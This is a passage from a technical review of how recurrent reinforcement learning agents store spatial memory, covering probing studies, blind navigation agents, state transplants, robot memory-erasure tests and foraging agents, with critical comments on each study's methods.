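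The pattern was weaker in harder tasks. When 30% of moves in the T-maze went in a random direction, the correlation was 0.55. It was about 0.6 in two tasks where the agent climbed a mountain using only noisy altitude readings. In one of these, the agent also didn't know which way it faced.

The increase in mutual information may not be due entirely to better memory. Lambrechts and colleagues measured it at different stages of training, using episodes that each agent produced at that stage. An agent that hardly moves visits few positions, so there is less to know about where it is. As it learns to walk to the junction, mutual information can rise even if the network still stores information the same way.

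The experiments also included variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the GRU's state came to hold less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. Shorter episodes may explain part of this decrease, since they give the variables less time to drift, but the decrease continued long after the agent had found the best policy. Training didn't remove all the irrelevant information. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the state still held more information about them than about the maze.

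Other studies also find belief information in recurrent networks. *Echo of Bayes* (2025) used probes to reconstruct belief distributions from the memory of agents trained with model-free methods. The reconstructions closely matched the true beliefs in two environments where the experimenters knew the true state and the agent did not. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* reports that a recurrent network trained only to estimate value also came to encode beliefs, but only if it was large enough. The evidence in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) is behavioural. Recurrent agents trained across many related tasks came to act almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian agent would.

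### Maze layouts in Memory Maze

The belief over a whole maze is far too large to compute, so in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) probed for the walls and objects directly. Each episode of their benchmark, Memory Maze, has a new random maze with several coloured objects. The agent repeatedly receives a colour and has to go to the matching object, so it benefits from remembering the objects and the routes between them.

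The probing test used 30,000 recorded runs of a scripted explorer, each 1,000 steps long, with 1,000 of the runs used for evaluation. All the networks received the same recordings, so differences in their behaviour could not affect the comparison. The scores cover only the second half of each run, by which point the explorer had had time to see most of a small maze.

The probe had four hidden layers. Besides the recurrent state, it received the agent's true position and heading, because the target was a map in fixed coordinates that the agent can't work out from first-person images. A linear probe did poorly because it can add the contributions of the position and the state, but can't use the position to shift or rotate a map that the state contains. To check that the larger probe wasn't producing the result by itself, Pasukonis and colleagues applied it to an untrained network, where its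 wall score was only marginally better than a constant guess.

The table gives the percentage of cells that the probe correctly labelled as wall or open floor, and the mean squared error for the objects' locations. The best recurrent network came from Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, and was trained with its state carried over from one training segment to the next.

| What the probe received | Walls, 9×9 | Walls, 15×15 | Object error, 9×9 | Object error, 15×15 |
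|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Features of the current image | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| State of a GRU | 90.0% | 80.2% | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| State of the best recurrent network | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| State of a network trained to give the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

Few cells differ between mazes, so a constant guess is right for 80.8% of cells and the 94.0% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Decoding from the best network's state closed 62% of the gap between the current image's score and a perfect score in the small mazes, but only 8% in the large ones. The state retained more about the objects, and even in the large mazes the error in decoding them was 40% lower than with the current image alone.

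The networks in the table learned to predict images or the answers themselves, not to earn rewards. Their results show that a recurrent network can store much of the layout of a small maze that is new to it, but not that it would learn to do so when trained with a policy gradient method. Pasukonis and colleagues trained IMPALA agents on the navigation task but did not probe them. In the smallest mazes, these agents found 23.4 objects per episode, compared with 26.4 for a human player. In the largest, they found 17.7, compared with 67.7 for the human.

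The agent whose network does best on probes may not be the best navigator. In the largest mazes, Dreamer found only 5.6 objects, although its network had the best probe scores. Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that training a policy on reward encourages a network to keep only what the task requires, while Dreamer's training encourages it to keep as much as possible. When they let the gradient from an object-location probe change Dreamer's network during training, Dreamer's score in 13×13 mazes rose from 21.4 to 37.3. This suggests that poor memory for objects had limited its score, although the extra training may also have improved its vision. The agent in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024), which also learns a model of its environment, later exceeded the human score in all but the largest mazes.

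### Position and landmarks in PPO agents

PPO agents have provided less evidence that reward alone produces a decodable position. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, some foraging agents had an extra loss that trained them to report their position from their recurrent state. A linear probe on that state could predict these agents' positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than a baseline based on their average movement. In agents without the extra loss, the probe did no better than chance.

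The researchers infer that the PPO objective alone didn't lead the network to encode position. That may go too far, since the agents without the loss moved in much the same way and did worse only in large arenas. Those agents may have tracked their position in a form that a linear probe can't read. The test was also fairly lenient, because the researchers trained the probe on the first 75% of each episode and scored it on the rest, which is a weaker check than testing it on unseen episodes. However, a single probe did work across many arenas.

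Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked how the training environment affects what a PPO agent's GRU encodes. An invisible goal was always in the top-right corner of an arena, at the end of a corridor. A pink wall blocked a shortcut into the corridor in some episodes and was absent in others. The chance that the shortcut was open ranged from 10% to 80% across agents. Agents trained with the shortcut open in 10% of episodes learned to take it about half the time, while those trained with it open in 30% or more took it almost always.

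Liu and Borisyuk mapped the average activity of each of the GRU's 64 units across the arena, rather than training a probe, and measured how consistent the activity was among neighbouring places. This consistency increased early in training, while the agents were learning the long route, and then levelled off. This happened at every shortcut frequency, so the training environment made little difference to this basic spatial coding.

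Liu and Borisyuk measured how strongly agents coded a landmark, a pink wall, by comparing each unit's map with and without the wall. Early in training, units responded more strongly to the wall in agents that saw it more often. By the end, the strongest responses were in agents that had seen it less often but had learned to use a shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a landmark for navigation strengthens its representation more than frequent exposure does.

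Liu and Borisyuk also found that the network's activity before the agent entered the corridor differed depending on which route the agent would take, and that this difference grew with training. Agents see different things as they improve, which could itself change the activity. The difference still grew when Liu and Borisyuk replayed one agent's actions through all the networks to give them all the same observations.

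This control rules out changes in behaviour as the only explanation for the growth but doesn't establish memory. An agent heading for the shortcut has a different view from one heading for the long route, so the current observation alone might distinguish them. And because the goal never moved, the agents could have stored its location in their weights. The study is better evidence about how training shapes a network's responses than about what the network remembers within an episode.

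Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained an LSTM agent with PPO to fly a simulated drone past other aircraft, then probed its recurrent state. When a supervisor briefly took over the controls, facts about the task became harder to decode from that state, and the risk of collision rose afterwards. Decoding the drone's position is a weak test of memory, because every observation includes its distances to the boundaries of the flight area, which largely give away its position. Readings of other aircraft and of the destination sometimes drop out, so decoding that information during the gaps is a better test.

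### Information that the policy may not read

A low probe score doesn't prove that useful information is missing. In the navigation study *LCLA* (2026), a linear probe recovered distances and directions almost perfectly from one network's internal code. It recovered almost nothing from a second code, predicted from less privileged inputs, and scored near zero on unseen episodes. Yet when the same frozen action network received each code, its actions agreed on the steering direction 84% of the time. The second code evidently held much of the information needed for steering, in a form that didn't resemble coordinates.

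A high score can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a policy computes the scores of four actions directly from a recurrent state of 64 numbers:

$$z = W h + c.$$

The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the four scores, so at most three combinations of the 64 numbers affect the next action. The state can vary in at least 61 independent directions without changing those probabilities. If the goal's location is encoded only in those directions, a probe can decode it perfectly even though it has no effect on the next action. The location might still affect later actions, because the recurrent update can move information into a direction that affects the action probabilities. Probing the state doesn't show whether this happens.

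## Layout memory in agents that cannot see

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied agents that had no camera. They fitted a probe to an agent's recurrent state, and also gave that state to a second agent to see whether the second agent navigated better. The paper was one of four to win an outstanding paper award at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, according to Georgia Tech.

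An agent without a camera can't recognize landmarks and can find walls only by bumping into them. If it later takes account of a wall it hit in another room, the information must come from its recurrent state.

### What the agent receives

The agents trained on the PointGoal task in scans of 483 real buildings. At every step, the network receives the coordinates of the goal and the agent's own position and heading, all measured from where the episode began. It also receives the previous action and a signal that changes once the goal is within half a metre. The agent can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and its movements and readings contain no noise. To succeed, it must stop within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

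The agent always receives the goal's coordinates and its own position as input, so it only has to remember the walls. The study therefore tests memory for the layout, not the goal.

The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each unit has an output and a memory cell, so the recurrent state contains $3 \times 512 \times 2 = 3{,}072$ numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps with DD-PPO, a form of PPO that distributes the work over many processors. A successful stop earned 2.5, and every other step earned

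$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal. This reward depends on the layout, since a step that leads around a wall earns something even if it takes the agent further from the goal in a straight line. But the reward is not an input to the network, and it is absent during testing. Nothing in the training asked the network to predict a map.

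The test had 1,008 episodes in 18 buildings that the agents had never entered. Each goal was between 1.2 and 30 metres away, and the shortest path to it was always at least 10% longer than the straight line.

### Reaching the goal by following walls

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of these episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, trained by another group on a larger set of buildings, had a success rate of 94.0% and an SPL of 83.0%. The blind agents were about as reliable but took longer routes. They succeeded in new buildings, so they weren't just recognizing a training layout, as the agent in the hidden maze apparently did.

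A high success rate doesn't require much memory of the layout, however. Wijmans and colleagues compared their agents with a "Bug" algorithm, a hand-written rule inspired by insects. It heads straight for the goal, and when it hits a wall, it follows the wall until it can head for the goal again. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to follow the wall left or right, so the researchers gave it the better choice each time. With this help it reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46%. The trained agents took more efficient routes without that help. They may have remembered the layout or relied on general knowledge of how buildings are arranged, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

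The trained agents also followed walls, and spent most of each episode close to one. This is a little surprising, since the reward favours short paths. The paper's explanation is that an agent has no better way to get around obstacles it can't see in a building it doesn't know. Even the training buildings were effectively unfamiliar, because coordinates were measured from a new random position and heading in each episode.

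To test this, the researchers trained a separate agent of the same kind in each of three buildings, using coordinates that stayed the same from episode to episode. These agents took nearly the shortest paths instead of following walls, with an average SPL of 99%, but they never reached the goal in a new building because their weights had stored the layout of the one they trained in.

### Detecting collisions

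The agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when a forward step moves it less than usual. A linear probe of the recurrent state detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy on held-out data. The researchers retrained the probe with a penalty that favours using few units, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. Those ten, out of 3,072, were enough for 96% accuracy. Their activity, plotted in two dimensions, fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for forward steps that met no obstacle, and two for turns.

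The paper compares these figures with 50% for random guessing, but always giving the more common answer would score higher if collisions are much rarer or much more common than free steps. Detecting a collision requires remembering only the previous position, so the result is not evidence of long memory. The researchers also didn't test whether altering the ten units changed the agent's behavior, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the information the probe reads from them.

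### Limiting how far back the state reaches

To find out how much history the agents use, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the recurrent state at every step from only the last $k$ observations:

$$h_{t-k} = 0, \qquad h_i = f(h_{i-1}, o_i) \quad \text{for } i = t-k+1, \dots, t.$$

With $k = 100$, for example, the state at step 500 depends on the observations from steps 401 to 500. A wall that the agent hit at step 300 can now affect the agent's actions only through where the agent stands.

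With $k = 1$, the agents almost never succeeded, because an agent without memory can't detect that it has hit a wall. If it walks forward into a wall and doesn't move, its next input can be exactly the same as the last one, with the same position, heading and previous action. The agents therefore need some memory, but a step or two would be enough to detect the collision.

The better evidence for long memory is that performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000, half the maximum episode length. The agents travelled 89 metres on average in that many steps. Training computed gradients over segments of only 256 steps, so the agents seem to benefit from steps much further back than any single gradient covered.

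Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. The agents had never trained with a limited memory, so the test puts them in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that had actually started its episode $k$ steps ago might not have taken the same actions since. Also, a zero state in training always came with a position of zero, but here it comes with whatever position the agent had reached. Some of the improvement at large $k$ may therefore come from the network having more time to recover from an unusual start. They argue that performance should still have levelled off early if the agents used only recent information, but they don't treat 1,000 steps as an exact measurement.

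They then trained agents under a fixed limit from the start. These agents did better than the original ones at the same limit, so unfamiliar conditions had caused part of the loss. Performance again tended to rise with $k$, though not with every increase. The largest limit they could feasibly train with was 256, because the network has to reprocess $k$ observations for every action. Agents with that limit still did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

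That comparison bears on whether the task needs long memory, since the limited agents were free to learn another solution. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers suspect that raising $k$ also made training less effective by acting like a larger batch, which might explain some of the shortfall at $k = 256$.

### The state transplant

The limit test shows that old observations matter to the agents, but it does not show what the agents retain from them. To find out, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent travel from a start S to a goal T, then passed its final recurrent state to a second navigator. The second navigator had the same inputs and network design but its own weights. It began at S, facing the direction the first agent had faced on reaching T, and had to reach T. Neither had trained in the test buildings, so anything the second navigator knew about a specific building at the outset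 must have come from the transplanted state.

The second agent learned to use such states through its own training, with the same method and buildings as the first. No gradient or reward passed back to the first agent, so it was not trained to store anything for the second.

With the transplanted state, the second navigator's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This gap overstates the benefit of the state because the researchers left out the 5% of episodes that the first agent failed, which had no completed journey to hand on. Leaving those out would by itself raise the first agent's SPL to about 66%. The controls provide a fairer comparison. One group of second navigators trained and started with an empty state, and another received the state of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's path. The table gives the SPL for the outward journey,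 with the control figures calculated from the reported gap of 13 points, and a measure in metres of how much of the first agent's detours the second navigator cut out.

| State at the start | SPL, S to T | Detours removed, S to T | Detours removed, T to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| From an untrained network | about 72% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| From the trained agent | 85.0% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

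The trained agent's state therefore raised SPL by about 13 points and the success rate by 4 points. The untrained network's state was no better than an empty one, even though that network had received the same sequence of positions. Passing a journey through an LSTM isn't enough to leave a record that a second navigator can learn to use, so the first agent must have learned to keep one during training.

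Wijmans and colleagues point out that the second navigator's SPL is about as high as that of the agent with the depth camera. The comparison favors the second navigator, because it receives a record of a completed journey, while the agent with the camera starts without one.

### The return journey and the shortcuts

The second navigator did equally well, within the margin of error, when it started at T and had to return to S. A stored sequence of turns could explain the shorter routes of the agents that Li and Liu evolved, but it would be of little use here because it would have to be reversed. The state evidently contains information that works in both directions. This could be a full map, but a list of places along a workable route would also be enough because the second navigator always receives its own position.

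To see how the second navigator saved distance, the researchers hand-marked the excursions in 216 of the first agent's journeys. An excursion is a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop, such as a trip into a dead end and back out. At least one excursion occurred in 62% of the journeys, and the average excursion took 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres.

They then compared the paths over the full set of test episodes. They averaged the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, in each direction. If the first agent entered a dead end that the second skipped, the points in the dead end are far from the second path, while every point on the second path may be close to the first. The difference between the two averages is the detour measure in the table. With the trained agent's state, it was more than twice as large as with either control.

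The second navigator also crossed places where the first agent had not been. In episodes where the first agent's route was less efficient than average, points on the second navigator's path averaged 0.32 metres from the first agent's path on the way out and 0.55 metres on the way back. The second navigator might cut diagonally across a room where the first agent had followed two walls. These distances are only one or two forward steps, and a navigator with an empty state would also stray from the first agent's path, so the deviations count as shortcuts only because the second navigator's routes were also more efficient.

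In a harder version, the second navigator received no readings of its position or heading and had to rely on the transplanted state and its own previous actions. It often succeeded when the goal was no more than 5 metres away. The return journey was easier of the two, because the second navigator could make progress just by turning around and walking forward. So the state by itself supports some navigation over short distances.

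### What the second navigator's training means for the result

The transplant shows that the first agent's state contains information about the building that a similar network can learn to use. In the terms used so far, this information is decodable, with navigation performance as the measure of success. The transplant does not prove that the first agent uses a map, because the second navigator has its own weights and learned during training to interpret the first agent's states. The first agent may have stored facts about an early room that never affected its own later actions.

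The controls rule out the objection that the second navigator did better because of its training or because its weights hold general knowledge about buildings. All three kinds of second navigator had those advantages, but only the one with the trained agent's state did much better.

The results don't settle where the shortcuts come from. The first agent's state may record only its path and the places where it hit something, while the second agent's weights hold the general fact that the middle of a room is usually empty. The second agent could then combine the two to cut the corner. Wijmans and colleagues conclude instead that the state itself contains inferences about unexplored space. The results fit either account, because the shortcuts are always produced by a second network that has learned what buildings are like.

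A stricter test would be to put the final state back into the first agent, without further training, and check whether its second journey was shorter. Li, Wu and colleagues did something similar successfully with their evolved maze agents. It might not work as well here, because the final state comes from just after the agent chose to stop, and the agent has never had to begin a journey from such a state.

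The limit test fills part of the gap because it concerns the first agent's own behaviour. Together, the two experiments show that the agent depends on observations from hundreds of steps ago and that its state contains information about the layout. The layout information plausibly explains this dependence, but neither experiment tested how the first agent responds when only that information is changed.

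### Maps and past positions

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a convolutional network as a probe to draw a floor plan from the agent's final state, marking each cell of a 96-by-96 grid as free or blocked. They scored the probe only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited, in buildings new to both the agent and the probe.

The score is the overlap between the predicted and the true map. For free floor, this is the number of cells that are free on both maps divided by the number that are free on at least one:

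$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{true}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{true}|}.$$

The average overlap was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network. A probe that marked the right number of cells as free would score about 32.5% if half of those cells were correct. Some decoded maps contained large mistakes. But the wide gap between the two networks shows that training made more of the layout decodable.

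The probe sometimes predicted walls that the agent had never touched. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the probe might add a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor. A blind agent can't have observed that wall, so the probe or the agent must have inferred it from what buildings are usually like. The paper therefore describes the agent's memory as necessary but not sufficient for these predictions.

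Another set of probes predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for probes given a state from a different journey. The state therefore contains a good deal of information about the particular path. The probes were also more accurate than this baseline at predicting the agent's position about 10 steps ahead.

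Positions on excursions were harder to decode than other past positions, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours. If so, this would partly explain the second navigator's shortcuts, since the state would hold only the useful part of the route. Forgetting detours would also be a sensible use of limited memory for an agent that only has to reach one goal.

The measure they used may exaggerate the effect. It divides the error by the distance between the past position and the present one:

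$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \hat s_{t-k} - s_{t-k} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-k} - s_t \rVert}.$$

An agent that has gone into a dead end and come back may have taken many steps but still be near where it was, so an error of 1 metre is a much larger relative error than it would be after a straight walk. The paper reports a similar distortion for predictions far into the future. Because the agent doubled back on some journeys, these predictions were worse than the baseline in relative error but about equal to it in metres. Forgetting has some separate support from a probe that marked, on a floor plan, every place the agent had visited. In the example shown, the probe was less confident along the excursion.

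### The same test with a depth camera

Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode maps from the state of an existing agent that had a depth camera and had trained on the same task. The results were mixed, though one might expect a sighted agent's state to contain a decodable map if a blind agent's does. They could only decode maps, not use the transplant, because this agent already took nearly the shortest paths and left a second navigator no room to improve.

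| Agent and measure | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Depth camera, overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Depth camera, balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one on overlap, but the trained network scored higher on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on free cells and the accuracy on blocked cells.

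The two measures can disagree because a probe that has learned almost nothing may still score well on overlap. If 43% of the cells are free and a probe marks every cell as free, its overlap is 43%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, since it is right about every free cell and wrong about every blocked one. The untrained network's scores are close to these, which is a reason to give more weight to balanced accuracy. On that measure, the trained network has a modest but real lead. Wijmans and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They add that an agent with a camera might keep something sparser than a floor plan, such as a network of connected places, and fill in the details from what it sees.

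To explain the difference, Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that a map emerges only if the learning problem has no easier solution. An agent that sees an obstacle can steer around it without having remembered it, and may learn only to do that. A blind agent doesn't have this option. The conjecture would also fit the results of Dhiman and colleagues, whose camera-equipped agents never learned to return faster to a goal in new mazes.

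### Has anyone tested the explanation?

A direct test would train agents that differ only in whether they can see, or in the range of their cameras, and compare what their states contain. Later studies come close to this test but do not quite match it.

In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) extend the argument with the example of an agent that has walked around a pillar and is about to bump into it. Training can correct the mistake by teaching the agent either to avoid obstacles in view or to consult a stored map. They expect training to favour avoiding visible obstacles, because the network then doesn't have to retain anything beyond the current step, and the gradient doesn't have to travel back through many steps to when the agent first saw the pillar.

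To fix this, they added a blind helper during training. The helper received the sighted agent's recurrent state and had to reach points 3 to 5 metres away. This resembles the state transplant, except that gradients flowed back from the helper, so the sighted agent learned to store what a blind navigator would need. The agent and the helper both learned by imitating shortest paths.

Bono and colleagues then decoded maps from the states. The overlap with the true map was 19.8% for the agent trained with the blind helper and 31.0% for an agent trained with PPO alone. But a planner could find a route on the decoded map to 66.5% of the reachable points for the first agent and only 37.9% for the second. The first agent's maps were thus less accurate in shape but more useful for finding routes. This is evidence that the need to navigate blind affects what a network stores. It doesn't confirm that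 sight keeps a map from emerging, because the two agents also differed in how they learned. Two agents that imitated shortest paths on the same long and short trips, but with sight throughout, had planning scores of 45.2% and 13.2%, depending on whether their recurrent state was reset or carried over between trips.

More direct evidence of maps in sighted agents comes from a wheeled robot. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) decoded a map of the 3-by-3-metre area around the robot from its GRU state. The errors were large where its depth sensors couldn't cover, so much of that map may reflect the current view.

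*Remember Where You Walk* (Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the lack of an incentive may not be the whole explanation. The researchers used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to explore mazes it had never seen. The robot sensed the height of the terrain around it and received an estimate of its position. They compared an LSTM with four other designs, including one of their own that stores information in a grid aligned with the maze. All five explored a similar share of the maze, between 65% and 83% on average. This part of the results fits the conjecture, since exploring well didn't require a lasting map.

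But Magnus and colleagues also trained every network to predict the maze's walls, and the LSTM still failed to remember them despite this direct training signal. Only the grid memory's prediction error fell substantially as the robot explored, from 0.33 to 0.1, and the other designs ended with errors more than three times as high. The LSTM also had to control the robot's legs, and each episode lasted 3,500 steps (70 seconds at 50 control steps per second). That is well beyond the roughly 1,000 steps over which the blind agents benefited from their history, so episode length may have mattered as much as what the robot could sense.

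## What agents with vision keep in memory

An agent with vision often doesn't need to remember a wall, because it can look again. Suppose it looks left at a junction, sees that the way is blocked, and then forgets. With turns of 10 degrees, checking again takes nine steps to turn left and nine to turn back, but doesn't lengthen its path. Remembering the wall would save only those 18 steps, so training does little to encourage it. Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to decode maps from an agent with a depth camera, which is consistent with this explanation.

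Looking again is much less useful when a passage turns a corner and then ends. Say the passage points towards the goal, so that an agent without memory enters it with probability $p = 0.9$ each time it reaches the junction. Each arrival is a fresh choice, and the agent enters the dead end

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 9$$

times on average before it tries the other way. An agent that remembers enters once at most. Training should therefore favour memory for places out of view and for routes already tried.

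Memory also helps when sensor readings have gaps. In the drone task of Conrad and colleagues, readings of other aircraft sometimes drop out. A feedforward PPO agent fell short of the required score, but the LSTM agent met it at every stage of training, including the last, with ten other aircraft.

### A robot's surroundings and its next few seconds

Janny and colleagues studied a physical robot over 262 episodes in a real building. They trained its network with PPO for 500 million steps in scans of other buildings, using a simulator that reproduced how the robot speeds up and slows down. The network picks one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed about three times a second. The robot reached its goal in 92.5% of 80 real episodes.

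The network is a two-layer GRU. It receives a colour image, distance readings from four depth sensors, its previous action and two estimates of its position. It also receives the goal's coordinates, measured from where the episode began, so it doesn't have to remember where the goal is. It still has to work out where the goal is relative to its current position, and it was trained to do this with a supervised loss, using correct answers from the simulator. So if a probe found the goal's direction in the recurrent state, that would not be evidence that the network had learned it from reward alone.

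In a test of how much each input contributed to success, the robot relied heavily on its wheel-based position estimate and distance readings, and much less on the colour image.

The local maps that Janny and colleagues decoded from the robot's state matched the real building's floor plan well, even around doors and glass walls. But the maps extend only 1.5 metres from the robot in each direction, which it covers in about two seconds at its usual speed limit of 0.7 metres per second. Nearly everything on them was in view or had been shortly before. Without a probe of the current sensor readings for comparison, the maps are weak evidence that the robot remembers a layout.

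Other probes predicted the robot's position up to 20 steps ahead, or just over 6 seconds. Across 39,000 simulated journeys in unfamiliar buildings, a linear probe was off by an average of 0.77 metres. The simulated robot could travel more than 6 metres in that time, so the state holds much information about where the robot is about to go. Janny and colleagues see this as a sign of short-range planning.

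The state has to contain some of this information, because the policy uses it to choose the next action. Conrad and colleagues give the same reason for why the drone's next action was easier to decode than anything else they tested. A robot also tends to keep moving the way it is already moving, and the paper doesn't report how well a prediction based on speed and direction alone would do. Another version of the probe was off by only 0.44 metres, but it also received the goal and the action taken just before each predicted position. For all but the nearest prediction, that action lay in the future, so the smaller error is weaker evidence about what the state contains.

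Over longer distances, Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct plans. They compared the robot's choices with those of a planner that had the floor plan. The robot and the planner tended to agree near doorways, but the robot failed every time on one journey where the walkable route was much longer than the straight line. In another episode, it headed into an area that a person at the starting point could have seen was closed off. Janny and colleagues call this "tunnel vision".

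One episode suggests that the robot remembered a route it had already tried. People were blocking a doorway, so the robot looked for a way around, failed, and came back. It then took a different door and reached the goal. The network's estimate of future reward, which it computes from the recurrent state, had turned negative during the detour and rose sharply when the robot abandoned it. An agent without memory would have had no record of the failed attempt. But this is a single episode, and the crowd may have looked different when the robot returned.

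### Erasing the robot's memory

Janny and colleagues then set the recurrent state to zero at regular intervals on the real robot. Each time, they also moved the origin of the coordinates to the robot's current position.

| When the state was cleared | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |
| Within 2 metres of the goal (default) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Same, and every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
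| Same, and every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Same, and every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |

Janny and colleagues explain the decline from 100% to 75% by saying that the robot forgets which areas it has explored and gets stuck. This fits the dead-end example, but the number of episodes is small. The caption implies 14 episodes per row, which can't produce 85%, 80% or 75%. These percentages fit 17, 16 and 15 successes out of 20, so each differs from the next by one episode.

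The 100% baseline may also be too high. The same default result appears in a test of decision delays where other scores are 92.9%, or 13 out of 14, so it probably comes from the smaller set of episodes. On the set of 20, the robot averaged 92.5% over four rounds. Compared with that average, clearing the state every 30 seconds led to one or two fewer successes in 20, and clearing it every 3 seconds led to three or four fewer.

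The average path efficiency of successful journeys (SPL divided by the success rate) was 63% by default and 75% when the state lasted only 3 seconds. This rise probably occurred because the hardest episodes became failures and dropped out of the average, not because forgetting improved the routes. Even so, the robot reached its goal in three quarters of the episodes with at most 3 seconds of memory, so most of its journeys evidently needed little beyond its current readings. The blind agents, by contrast, kept benefiting from up to about 1,000 steps of history.

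The largest effect in the table is the harm from not clearing the state near the goal. The robot then succeeded in only 40% of episodes. Janny and colleagues report that a fresh state helps with the last metre and keeps the robot from stopping too early. They link the problem to the fixed goal coordinates, which the network must keep converting as the robot moves, using noisy estimates of its position.

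The old state may not have caused the problem, because the coordinates restarted at the same moment. A robot 2 metres from its goal with a blank state and new coordinates is in effect starting a very short, easy episode. Restarting the coordinates does make the periodic erasures a fairer test, since a zeroed state can otherwise lower the score just by being unfamiliar to the network.

### Foraging beyond the field of view

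The robot's task rarely required information about distant places. ForageWorld, the environment in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, requires much more of it. The arena measures 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, about 1% of the total. The agent eats cows, which wander out from fixed food patches. An emptied patch takes time to refill, so the agent must leave and later find its way back while avoiding predators. Every episode has a new arena, so the weights can't store the patches' locations.

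The agents use a GRU and were trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. The reward depends only on whether health, food, water and energy are above half, with no bonus for exploring. Even so, the agents begin an episode by looping out from the starting point in different directions, gradually covering most of the arena, before they settle into direct routes between known patches.

Agents without recurrence often got trapped in small loops and died much sooner than recurrent agents. This is good evidence that recurrent agents benefit from their history, though avoiding a small loop may require only a memory of the last few moves. Their direct routes back to distant patches are better evidence that they remember places.

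The researchers also analysed 7,978 returns to patches to learn what the agents remember about each one. They found that agents favoured patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows, and were slightly less likely to return to patches where they had met predators. In a later account of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the researchers conclude that an agent tracks such facts over hundreds or thousands of steps and uses them to choose where to eat.

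The choices don't require that much memory. The analysis used the moment 50 steps before the agent ate and counted the patch where it ate as its choice. An agent that wandered between patches at random would also eat more often where there were more cows and fewer predators to drive it away. A recently visited patch is likely to be close by, and the analysis did not include distance.

### When decoding and behaviour come apart

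A linear probe could decode these agents' position only if they had been trained with an extra loss to output it, although agents trained without that loss moved in much the same way. Removing 90% of the network's weights during training made position moderately easier to decode and left the agents' performance about the same.

A high probe score may therefore reflect an extra training target more than what the agent learned from reward. Position was decodable for 50 to 100 steps in agents that had been trained to report it, which is little evidence of what PPO alone would produce.

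A low score is also weak evidence that the agent is lost. The agents without the extra loss still navigated, and they may have done so by storing something other than their position, such as the direction of the nearest known patch.

The paper attributes the lower performance in large arenas without the extra loss to the missing record of position. That is plausible, but an extra training signal can also help a network learn in other ways. Distinguishing these explanations would require altering the position stored in the agent's state and checking whether the agent walks to the wrong place.

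### Why positions are hard to remember

Standard recurrent networks may have difficulty remembering places, even when that memory would be useful. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* that LSTMs and GRUs are good at remembering what an agent saw and in what order, but poor at remembering where those things were.

The difficulty comes from the robot's own movement. Suppose a landmark is $x$ metres ahead and $y$ metres to the left. If the robot turns left by an angle $\theta$, the landmark's position relative to the robot becomes

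$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

After a quarter turn to the left, a landmark that was 3 metres ahead is 3 metres to the right. To keep its memory correct, the network must multiply every landmark's stored coordinates at each step by numbers that depend on the latest turn.

An LSTM computes its candidate for new content by adding a contribution from the input to one from the old state. Its gates do multiply, but each gate only scales a single number by a factor between 0 and 1. It can make a coordinate fade but can't reverse its sign or exchange it with another. Yang and colleagues add a factor $s_t$ that the network computes from the current input:

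$$\tilde c_t = \tanh\big(s_t \odot (W_x o_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\big), \qquad s_t = W_s o_t + b_s.$$

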